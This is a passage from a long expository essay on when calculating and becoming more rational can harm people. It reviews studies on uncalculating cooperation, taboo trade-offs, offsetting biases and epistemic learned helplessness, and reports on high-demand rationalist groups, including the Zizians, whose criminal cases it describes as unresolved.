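If the helper looks, the relationship must be worth more than the largest temptation for cooperation to survive. Here the relationship is worth 10 and the largest temptation is 30, so cooperation can survive only if the helper doesn't look.

The same conditions determine when calculation does no harm. If the high temptation were 8 instead of 30, a helper who looked would still choose to help, and the partner would have no reason to mind. The partner would also have no need to leave if they lost 5 instead of 20 when let down, because help on ordinary days would outweigh the loss. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who could cut someone out of a deal but would gain little compared with the value of the partnership.

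Nothing in the game conflicts with maximising expected utility. The helper can work out once whether the relationship is worth more than the average temptation, and then stop calculating. For someone deciding alone, free information never lowers expected utility, because they can always ignore it. Looking harms the helper only because the partner sees it and reacts.

The argument therefore depends on people being able to tell who is calculating. Someone who could look in secret would earn 20.5 in the example instead of 10. Hoffman and colleagues reply that people often give themselves away by the questions they ask, by hesitating or by blushing. They think this assumption is more realistic than Frank's, because it doesn't require a feeling that binds someone for the future. But they admit nobody has shown that people can't learn to display love while still attending to the costs.

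The model also doesn't predict that not looking will always arise, because a world where helpers always let partners down and partners always leave is stable too. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations that gradually adopt whatever earns more, starting from thousands of random mixtures. Some settled on not looking and others on mutual distrust. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) extended the idea to a game without repeated rounds.

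*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a related model, in which people choose partners by whether they contributed to a joint effort. Contributing wins trust because it shows that a person is willing to make sacrifices, and the size of the benefit makes no difference. When loyalty is in doubt, people may demand a sacrifice as a gesture, even from someone with a legitimate excuse. So a person who skips a ceremony because they think it achieves nothing could lose trust, even if they are right.

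### Experiments on checking the cost

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that tested the theory. In one, people could find out exactly what helping would cost them before deciding whether to help. In the other, the researchers measured how long people spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating helpers did turn out to be more trustworthy.

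Holzmeister and colleagues repeated 26 online experiments, choosing one central result from each paper. The one from Jordan and colleagues did not replicate, although the replication had 1,826 participants and the original had 735. The new estimate was also significantly smaller than the original. This counts seriously against the paper, but it covers only one result. The paper makes three separate claims: that people calculate less when others are watching, that observers trust them more for it, and that they deserve the trust.

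Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, tested all three claims in a larger study. They ran five experiments, each with 1,306 pairs of people in Britain. Both members of a pair, A and B, first learned that someone had given all their 10 pence to another player, who kept all of it after the researchers tripled it to 30 pence. A also had 10 pence, and could pay to give the victim 15 pence in some experiments or to take 15 pence from the cheat in others. A knew only that this would cost between nothing and 10 pence, but could check the exact cost, which was always 5 pence.

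B then received 10 pence and decided how much of it to send to A. The researchers tripled whatever B sent, and A decided what share to return. The amount B sent measured trust, and the share A returned measured trustworthiness. Half of the Bs could take into account whether A had checked the cost, and the other half knew only whether A had helped or punished.

Engeler and Raihani found again that not checking the cost of helping signals trustworthiness, but the evidence that observers trust helpers more for not checking was mixed. The second finding matters more to someone worried about their reputation, because a helper who calculates loses little if other people don't notice or don't care.

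The pattern did not extend to punishment. People who punished the cheat without checking the cost were no more trustworthy than those who checked first. But among people who chose not to punish, those who hadn't checked were more trustworthy. A likely reason is that someone who refuses to punish at any price dislikes hurting people, while someone who checks and then refuses has probably found the price too high. Engeler and Raihani expected the opposite for people who refused to help, because refusing without checking looks especially bad when the help might have been free.

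In two of the experiments, A knew the cost and could check how much the victim would gain or the cheat would lose. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people dislike it when others weigh their own costs, but want them to weigh the costs to everyone else. Voters, for example, want a politician to count the likely deaths before a war but not the likely votes. The experiments gave mixed results on this. They are also a weak test of the whole theory, because the most anyone could lose by helping was 10 pence and the theory is about large, rare temptations.

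Some evidence comes from stories instead of games. In 2013 Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro had people read about someone who found a lost wallet. Readers thought better of a finder who returned it without hesitating than of one who hesitated first. When the finder kept the money, they thought worse of one who decided quickly than of one who hesitated. People seem to infer from the speed of a decision how sure the person was, which makes a good choice look better and a bad one look worse.

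### Advice on hard problems

These findings don't mean that people look down on careful thought in general. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 11 studies with people and two with versions of ChatGPT, whose ratings were similar to people's. Participants read short descriptions of people solving complex problems, either by following their intuition and spending little time or by reflecting deeply and spending a lot. Some descriptions also gave the person's past accuracy as very high or very low. Participants rated how good at reasoning and how smart each person was, and how far they would follow the person's advice.

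Participants rated the deliberate thinkers higher at every level of accuracy, even in a study that gave both kinds of thinker the same 95% score on a reasoning test. The preference also appeared in France and India, and when participants had only about six seconds to read a description and rate the person. In one study, participants could win £1 by betting on which of four people would solve a problem. About 77% bet on the accurate deliberate thinker and 22% on the accurate intuitive one, though both were described as very accurate. Most people therefore either expected the deliberate thinker to do better than the description implied, or used deliberation to break a tie.

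These studies measure trust in a person's ability to solve reasoning problems, whereas B in the money game has to trust A's intentions. The answers to the three questions also correlated so closely, at about 0.8 to 0.9, that participants were probably giving a single opinion of each person's ability. So people could value someone's advice on mortgages and still doubt that person as a friend.

De Neys and Raoelison mention two kinds of question that their result probably doesn't cover. Someone who has to think hard about 5 + 5 looks slow rather than careful. A partner who asks "Do you love me?" wants a quick answer because it seems more authentic.

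In five experiments reported in *Deciding to be authentic* (2022), Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo found that people recommend intuition for some kinds of decision and deliberation for others. People saw intuitive choices as more authentic, meaning truer to the person making them, and recommended intuition where this mattered. When the researchers made authenticity seem more important, people recommended intuition more. This fits the difference between the two kinds of trust, because others can learn something about a person's feelings from a quick choice of spouse but not from a quick choice of pension fund.

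### Trade-offs that people consider taboo

People can take offence when someone merely considers certain choices. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for weighing something sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In a 2000 study, he and colleagues had people read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million to save a five-year-old boy or use it for other hospital needs. People disapproved of an administrator who let the boy die, but they also thought worse of one who saved him after long thought than of one who saved him at once.

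Other participants read about an administrator who had to choose which of two children to save. Tetlock calls this a tragic trade-off, because both sides are sacred. These participants thought better of an administrator who took a long time to decide. So people objected to long thought about whether a child was worth the money, not to long thought in itself.

One explanation, from the theory of not looking, is that someone who will consider the price of a child's life may one day find a price high enough to accept. Hoffman and colleagues predict that taboos exist mainly where temptations are large but rare and giving in does great harm, as with selling a child or betraying a country. Nobody has yet shown that taboos follow this pattern.

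Such taboos can be harmful. Suppose the $1 million would save one child through a transplant or ten through better emergency care. An administrator who refuses to compare the two and funds the transplant keeps everyone's trust, but nine more children die. Hoffman and colleagues argue that in policy generally, people who refuse to consider a trade-off gain trust while society is worse off.

Even using a base rate can break a taboo. In another of Tetlock's experiments, participants judged an insurance company that set prices by each neighbourhood's fire risk. When the high-risk neighbourhoods were also mostly Black, many liberal participants thought it was wrong to use the statistics. Ignoring a base rate is an error under Bayes' rule, but these participants were judging how a company should treat its customers. Someone can accept that the neighbourhoods differ in risk and still object to charging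 people more because of who their neighbours are.

People also judge someone's character by their answers to moral problems. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported in 2016 that people were more willing to trust someone who refused to kill one person to save several than someone who would do it, and in economic games they trusted the person who refused with more money. A study that Everett and others published in 2021, with about 24,000 people in 22 countries, found that leaders lost trust if they would sacrifice some people for the greater good, but gained it if they wanted to help everyone equally, whatever their nationality. These studies measured reactions to the conclusion, not to the calculation, but they suggest that people worry most about a willingness to harm others.

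### Whether deliberation makes people more selfish

People would have a better reason to distrust calculation if it made people selfish. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported evidence that it does. In their experiments, four strangers each got 40 cents and decided how much to put into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each person got back only half a cent for every cent they contributed. If everyone contributed everything, each would end up with 80 cents, but each person could do better by keeping their own money.

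People who decided faster contributed more. Rand and colleagues also told some people to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds, and the first group contributed more. They proposed that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in daily life, where they meet again and care about their reputations, and that deliberation gives people time to notice that this game is anonymous and happens once.

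But many people in the first group missed the 10-second limit, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. In 2017 Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories, with plans registered in advance. About 66% of the people under time pressure took too long. When they left out everyone who broke the time rules, as the original study had, the group under time pressure contributed about 10 percentage points more. When they included everyone, the difference was close to zero (−0.4 points).

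Leaving people out of the analysis can create a difference like this by itself. Suppose that a third of people are quick deciders who give 65%, and the rest are slow deciders who give 50%, whatever the time limit. The average contribution is 55%. Under time pressure, only the quick deciders answer in time, so only they stay in the analysis, and the average is 65%. In the group told to wait, almost everyone does, and the average is still 55%. The gap is 10 points, although the time limit hasn't changed anyone's behaviour.

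Gustav Tinghög and colleagues had already raised this problem in 2013. They used a simpler choice, which more people could make in time, and found no significant effect.

In *Reflections on the Time Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, Rand (2017) accepted that time pressure was a limited way to study how deliberation affects cooperation, but still concluded that deliberation reduces it in anonymous one-off games. He cited his 2016 meta-analysis, which had more than 15,000 observations and no sign of publication bias. It included other ways of encouraging intuition, such as making people remember something while they decide or telling them to rely on their feelings.

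A later meta-analysis counts against him. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments with more than 29,000 people and found a small overall effect, but no detectable effect once they excluded six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Those six are the hardest to interpret, because telling people to follow their emotions may also suggest that they ought to be generous.

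In a 2024 meta-analysis, Valerio Capraro covered a wider range of social behaviour, including altruism, honesty and the punishment of unfairness. He concluded that intuition favours self-preservation, leading people to avoid being harmed, to avoid harming others (especially when this could also endanger themselves), and to dislike getting less than others. If he is right, intuition is neither generous nor selfish in general, and the effect of stopping to think will depend on the decision.

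A few more seconds of thought is also a poor model of extreme rationality, which involves long study of formal methods. Economics students may be the closest comparison, since they learn a theory in which the selfish choice is often the rational one. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students play a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. About 60% of the economics students chose betrayal, compared with 39% of other students. Economics may attract people who would have chosen betrayal anyway. The theory may also lead students to betray others because they expect to be betrayed. Researchers would have to follow the same students before and after the course, and compare them with similar students who never took it, to find out whether studying economics makes people more selfish.

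## Why becoming partly more rational can leave a person worse off

Economics students learn that in a prisoner's dilemma played once, each player does better by betraying the other. A student who then betrays a colleague is worse off for having learned this, even though it is true, because they mistake an ongoing relationship for a one-time game. Writers on LessWrong call this the "valley of bad rationality", a period when someone who has begun to study rationality does worse than before and has to learn much more to recover.

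In *Incremental Progress and the Valley*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains that the theorems supporting Bayes' rule and expected utility apply to people who follow them perfectly. No theorem guarantees that a flawed reasoner who comes a little closer to the ideal will do a little better, and he points out that none exists because the claim is false.

A person whose credences are 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain will pay $105 for tickets that together return $100. If they cut the 0.30 to 0.25, their credences obey the laws of probability, but if the day stays dry, the sum of their squared errors rises from 1.05 to 1.13. Changing the credences to 0.725 and 0.275 instead would have brought them slightly closer to the truth whether or not it rained.

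### The theory of the second best

Economists had already proved something similar. An economy is efficient when it meets all of a set of conditions. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy. They also showed that an economy that meets more of the conditions is not necessarily better than one that meets fewer.

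Suppose one firm makes all the paint in a country. Buyers value the Qth tonne at 100 − Q, and each tonne costs the firm 20 to make. Each tonne also does 40 of damage to a river, which the firm doesn't pay for. The total benefit to everyone is 40Q − Q²/2, which is highest at 40 tonnes.

| Policy | Tonnes made | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 800 |
| Introduce competition | 80 | 0 |
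| Charge for the pollution | 20 | 600 |
| Do both | 40 | 800 |

A paint monopolist makes too little paint because it wants to keep the price up, but if it also pollutes for free, that leads it to make more. The two faults can offset each other exactly, and a government that then corrects only one of them does harm.

### Overconfidence and loss aversion

Loss aversion and overconfidence can offset each other. Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining 150 or losing 100, so it gains 25 on average. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains values it at 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25 and declines it. If they also overestimate the chance of success at 65%, they value it at 0.65 × 150 − 0.35 × 200 = 27.5 and accept it. Correcting only their overconfidence would lead them to turn down a good project.

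Removing only the person's loss aversion can also do harm. Suppose a second project has an even chance of gaining 80 or losing 100, and so loses 10 on average. The table shows how the person would value both projects. The last column gives the smallest potential gain for which they would risk losing 100.

| Biases corrected | Gain of 150 | Gain of 80 | Smallest gain accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27.5, accepts | −18, declines | 108 |
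| Overconfidence only | −25, declines | −60, declines | 200 |
| Loss aversion only | 62.5, accepts | 17, accepts | 54 |
| Both | 25, accepts | −10, declines | 100 |

A person with both biases makes a mistake only when the possible gain is between 100 and 108. If they correct only their overconfidence, they wrongly decline every project with a possible gain between 100 and 200.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, traces this pair of opposing biases to the habit of treating each problem as unique. Managers are too optimistic when they look only at the plan for a project and not at how similar projects turned out, and too cautious when they look only at the project's risk and not at all the other projects the firm will take on. Kahneman once worked on a school curriculum with a team that expected to finish within two and a half years but took eight.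 During the project he asked a member about similar teams, and the man recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years.

Looking at many projects together helps even someone who remains loss averse. Suppose they can take on ten independent projects like the first one. If they judge each separately, each has a value of −25 and they decline all ten. Together, the projects gain 250 on average and produce a net loss only 17% of the time. Counting losses double reduces the total's value to about 190, so they accept all ten if they judge them together. Someone who had learned to do this could safely give up their overconfidence.

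It is uncertain how often the two biases offset each other in real life. Some average estimates of loss aversion are as low as 1.3, and at that level the person would accept the first project even without overconfidence, because its value to them would be 75 − 65 = 10. If this person's loss aversion is not a mistake, they are right to decline the project, and their overconfidence was leading them into gambles that were bad for them.

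### Doubting only the other side

Knowledge about biases can also do harm when people use it selectively. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky recalled telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% sure, they are right only about 70% of the time. He quickly added that she should be just as sceptical of her own views. She was delighted and said she would use the finding all the time.

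Suppose someone has read ten studies of a disputed policy, five on each side. They treat each study as odds of 3 to 1 for its conclusion, so the studies cancel out and leave them at 50%. In fact the studies are all rather sloppy and deserve only 1.5 to 1. After a course on research methods, this person notices the flaws in the five studies they dislike but not in the other five. The evidence now seems to favour their side by

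3⁵ / 1.5⁵ = 32 to 1

which is a credence of 97%. They used to give all ten studies the wrong weight and now give five of them the right one. But the correct answer is still 50%, and they have moved a long way from it.

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found this kind of selective scrutiny in a 2006 study. Students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They rated the arguments on their own side as stronger, spent longer on the opposing ones and thought of more objections to them. The bias was strongest in students who knew the most about politics, presumably because they could think of more objections.

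Yudkowsky used Taber and Lodge's result to argue that knowledge can make people worse reasoners. But Taber and Lodge measured knowledge of politics, not of biases. Later studies of numeracy mostly found that people who were better with numbers were no more one-sided than others. Debiasing training has reduced biased answers on average. The philosophy students who took a semester-long course on common errors became only slightly more sceptical of sound arguments. Some people probably use what they learn only against their opponents, but there is little evidence that this is the usual result.

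### Inconsistency as protection

*Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009), by the LessWrong member Phil Goetz, makes a more general argument. Goetz wrote that every culture contains dangerous ideas, along with often illogical habits that stop people from acting on them. For example, many Americans believe that the Bible is the word of God but would never think of stoning an adulterer. People who grow up in a religion learn which of its rules everyone ignores, whereas converts may try to follow them all. Goetz remembered missionaries' stories of new converts who refused to let women teach them, or who decided that everyone in the village must confess their sins to everyone they had wronged.

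Someone who learns to reason consistently may notice that they don't act on something they say they believe. They can resolve the inconsistency by giving up the belief or by acting on it. If the belief is dangerous and they choose to act on it, they would have been better off staying inconsistent.

Goetz's evidence is weak. One commenter pointed out that choosing a religion usually takes some zeal, so converts might be more zealous than others even if nobody had learned to ignore a rule. Goetz also thought that Western education made some Muslims apply logic to the Koran and turn to violence, and he cited a figure that over half of 75 terrorists had attended a Western college. But planners of attacks on Western targets may prefer recruits who can speak the language and travel easily, which would produce the same pattern.

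Inconsistency can also keep people from acting on good ideas. Goetz noted that Americans long said all people are equal while keeping slaves and denying women the vote. The people who took equality literally helped end both. Goetz suggested being careful when one's conclusions differ from everyone else's, though he thought most people are already too careful about this. He also suggested treating disgust at a conclusion as a warning. Heeding that warning might have stopped a would-be terrorist, but many people were once disgusted by the idea of racial equality.

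### Refusing an argument one cannot fault

Alexander defended a stronger protection in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, arguing that people are often right to reject an argument even when they can't find anything wrong with it. He had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that historians had misdated ancient Egypt by centuries, and found him convincing. Then a critic convinced him, and then a reply to the critic did. He concluded that in ancient history his feeling of being convinced was almost no evidence that a claim was true, and that he should believe the professors.

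A person who follows Bayes' rule may barely change their mind after hearing a convincing argument. Suppose that 1% of unorthodox theories about ancient history are true. A good writer would convince an amateur 95% of the time when defending a true theory and 90% of the time when defending a false one. An amateur who finds the case convincing should then raise their credence only from 1% to about 1.1%. An expert who would be convinced by true theories just as often, but by false ones only 10% of the time, should raise it to about 9%.

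Alexander thought that most people who stubbornly ignore clever arguments are right to do so, because otherwise anyone who argues well could talk them into anything. He noticed that even the cleverest people he knew ignored some philosophical arguments. For example, they could not refute the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation, but they didn't live as if it were true.

But cautious people also ignore the few strange arguments that are right. If everyone behaved like the amateur in the example, nobody would find the one true theory in a hundred. Experts therefore need to examine such arguments, and amateurs who want to judge for themselves need to know how easily a false argument can convince them. Someone who has learned to follow arguments wherever they lead without learning this may do worse than someone who never listens to them.

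### High-demand groups among rationalists

The rationalist community that formed around LessWrong encourages its members to act on unusual conclusions, so it is a natural place to look for this kind of harm. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs. Some did no harm, and Brennan thinks the community as a whole works well. Brennan belongs to the community and interviewed ten people connected with such groups, including former partners and a family friend. These ties gave Brennan unusual access, though an outsider might have been more detached.

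One of the groups, Leverage Research, tried to build a complete theory of human psychology. Its members drew diagrams of their own minds and practised stating what they "really" believed. A member who said during this practice that they didn't love their partner might end the relationship, even if they were only briefly annoyed. Some members came to believe in demons, and factions within the group ended up fighting each other with occult rituals.

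Another group, Black Lotus, was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, taught that people always act from hidden selfish motives. One former member thought this teaching did more harm than the pressure to take drugs or the sexual violations, because it took so long to trust anyone again.

The best-known example is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists around Ziz LaSota. Police and prosecutors have linked the group to six deaths, including those of two members. Reports through November 2026 describe no conviction for any of the killings.

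The first death was in California in November 2022. Several people allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with knives and a sword, and he shot one of them dead. Prosecutors charged two of the others with murder over that death, and their trial is due to start in January 2027. The lawyer for one of them says his client is not guilty, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). Lind was expected to be an important witness, but he was stabbed to death in January 2025, and another associate of the group is charged with his murder.

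In December 2022 someone shot a married couple dead at their home in Pennsylvania. Ramer reported in June 2026, in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, that prosecutors had charged the couple's daughter and believed she had not acted alone. She had earlier denied killing them. Barmann (2026) reported in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged* that the district attorney said there was still no "smoking gun".

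The last two deaths were in Vermont in January 2025, when a border agent and a member of the group died in a shoot-out at a traffic stop. The woman accused of murdering the agent has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported that her hearing in September 2026 was the first in more than a year. The judge was concerned that evidence was being exchanged too slowly and set another hearing for 23 November.

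The known charges against LaSota do not include murder. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses her of possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. According to Newsday, she also faces state gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland and a charge of obstructing the investigation in Pennsylvania. Newsday also quotes a statement that she rejects the term Zizian. The Associated Press reported that a judge ordered an evaluation of whether she was mentally fit for trial. In November 2026, Fenton reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself in the federal case.

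### What went wrong in these groups

Many academics who study such groups think the beliefs matter less than threats, lack of sleep and isolation. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed. Brennan is convinced that the Zizians' violence followed from an obscure version of decision theory, under which a person should always escalate when threatened.

The idea resembles Frank's story of Jones, whose known temper protects his briefcase. But a policy of fighting back works only if the other side knows about it and backs down because of it. Let G be the cost of giving in, including any further demands it invites, D the cost of a fight, and q the probability that the other side backs down. Always fighting is better than giving in only when

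(1 − q) × D < G

If a fight is 1,000 times as bad as having to move house, the policy makes sense only if the landlord backs down more than 99.9% of the time. Someone who adopted it without checking this would be taking a clever idea literally while ignoring the condition that made it sensible.

Brennan's evidence is that the Zizians had argued for this theory for years before the violence, and that the man accused of killing Lind seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. But Brennan admits that any account of the group is speculative, since it has no former members to ask. The explanation also assumes that the charges are true. People in a community that takes ideas very seriously may overrate ideas as causes, and many people have read about unusual decision theories without hurting anyone.

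Another possible explanation is that the community attracts vulnerable people. Yudkowsky's early essays seem to promise a way of thinking that will solve a person's problems and let them help save humanity. This appeals most to people in serious difficulty, and many members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay rent. Such people also find it harder to leave. But vulnerability does not explain everything. Mike Blume, a member of Benton House, an early rationalist group house, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community, which helped him learn useful skills and become less depressed. He now works as a programmer.

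Isolation came up in many of the interviews. Leverage's researchers lived together, mostly dated one another, and relied on the organisation for meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis. The research groups kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier ones couldn't correct the others. When a follower in Black Lotus objected to something the leader had done, the leader would ask several others about it. If only one took his side, he sent that person to talk to the objector. If each of four followers has a 25% chance of agreeing with him, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, so the objector will usually hear from someone who seems to be an independent witness.

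Brennan also noticed that groups did better when they had a goal in the outside world, such as building a dome or launching a cryptocurrency. They did worse when members spent up to ten hours at a time discussing one another's feelings and motives. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people need good feedback to develop sound judgment. A group can see whether its dome stands, but it has no comparably clear way to find out that its theory of someone's hidden motives is wrong.

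These causes probably worked together, and a handful of groups is too few to separate them. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, told Brennan that rationalists who distrust ordinary experts may end up relying on some other authority. They would then have given up one way of catching mistakes before finding a better one, the kind of half-finished improvement Goetz warned about. Brennan points out that the same willingness to differ from others led rationalists to reach correct views about Covid while many people were still saying that masks didn't work.

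None of this shows that such groups are more common among rationalists than elsewhere. One interviewee thought that they aren't, and that rationalist groups only get more attention because their justifications are unusual. Finding out would require counting the harmful groups in several communities, using the same definition, and dividing by the size of each community. Brennan does not attempt this, and chose these groups because they were known to have gone wrong. Brennan also notes that many San Francisco Bay Area groups with no connection to rationalism become obsessed with psychology, so the location may be part of the explanation.

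### Whether further steps make up the loss

Yudkowsky accepts that the first steps can be painful. In the essay on Read the Sequences, he quotes a reader who lost their religious faith and then their religious girlfriend. Six months after she left, the reader was still miserable but preferred this to being happy with false beliefs. Another reader had gone through the same thing about six years earlier and had recovered.

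Yudkowsky's main reply is that people who argue for keeping an illusion usually consider only the step of giving it up and ignore what a person could do next. Surveys that find religious people happier, for example, compare the average believer with the average atheist, who may have done nothing to replace what religion provided. Someone who refuses the first step also gives up all the steps beyond it. Yudkowsky adds that there is no guarantee a step backward will help.

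Suppose a person's judgment contains two errors, each of size 1. If both push the same way, the total error is 2, and correcting one reduces it to 1. If they push in opposite directions, they cancel, and correcting one raises the total from 0 to 1. When the two cases are equally likely, a correction hurts as often as it helps. But large errors often do disproportionate harm. If the harm is the square of the error, correcting one error cuts the average harm from 2 (the average of 4 and 0) to 1.

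More generally, if c is the chance that the errors offset each other, the average harm is 4(1 − c) before the correction and 1 after it. Correcting one error is worthwhile on average when c is below 75%. If harm is proportional to the error instead of its square, the threshold is 50%. A person who has found one error and knows nothing about the others should usually correct it, unless natural selection or long practice has fitted the errors to each other. In Johnson and Fowler's model of contests, for example, overconfidence makes up for people's failure to weigh the prize against the harm from fighting.

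There is less support for the claim that becoming still more rational makes up for the loss. Yudkowsky relies on his own experience of working on confusing questions, at which he thinks a person who clung to comforting illusions would do far worse. He admits that he knows much less about motivation and happiness, and that any particular person may never get far enough to benefit. The Center for Applied Rationality's survey of its workshops can't settle this, for the reasons already given. Testing the claim would require following people through years of study, including those who gave up, because people who find that it makes their lives worse are probably the first to stop. Researchers would also have to specify in advance how much study is enough, because otherwise a defender of the claim could always say that an unhappy rationalist hadn't gone far enough.
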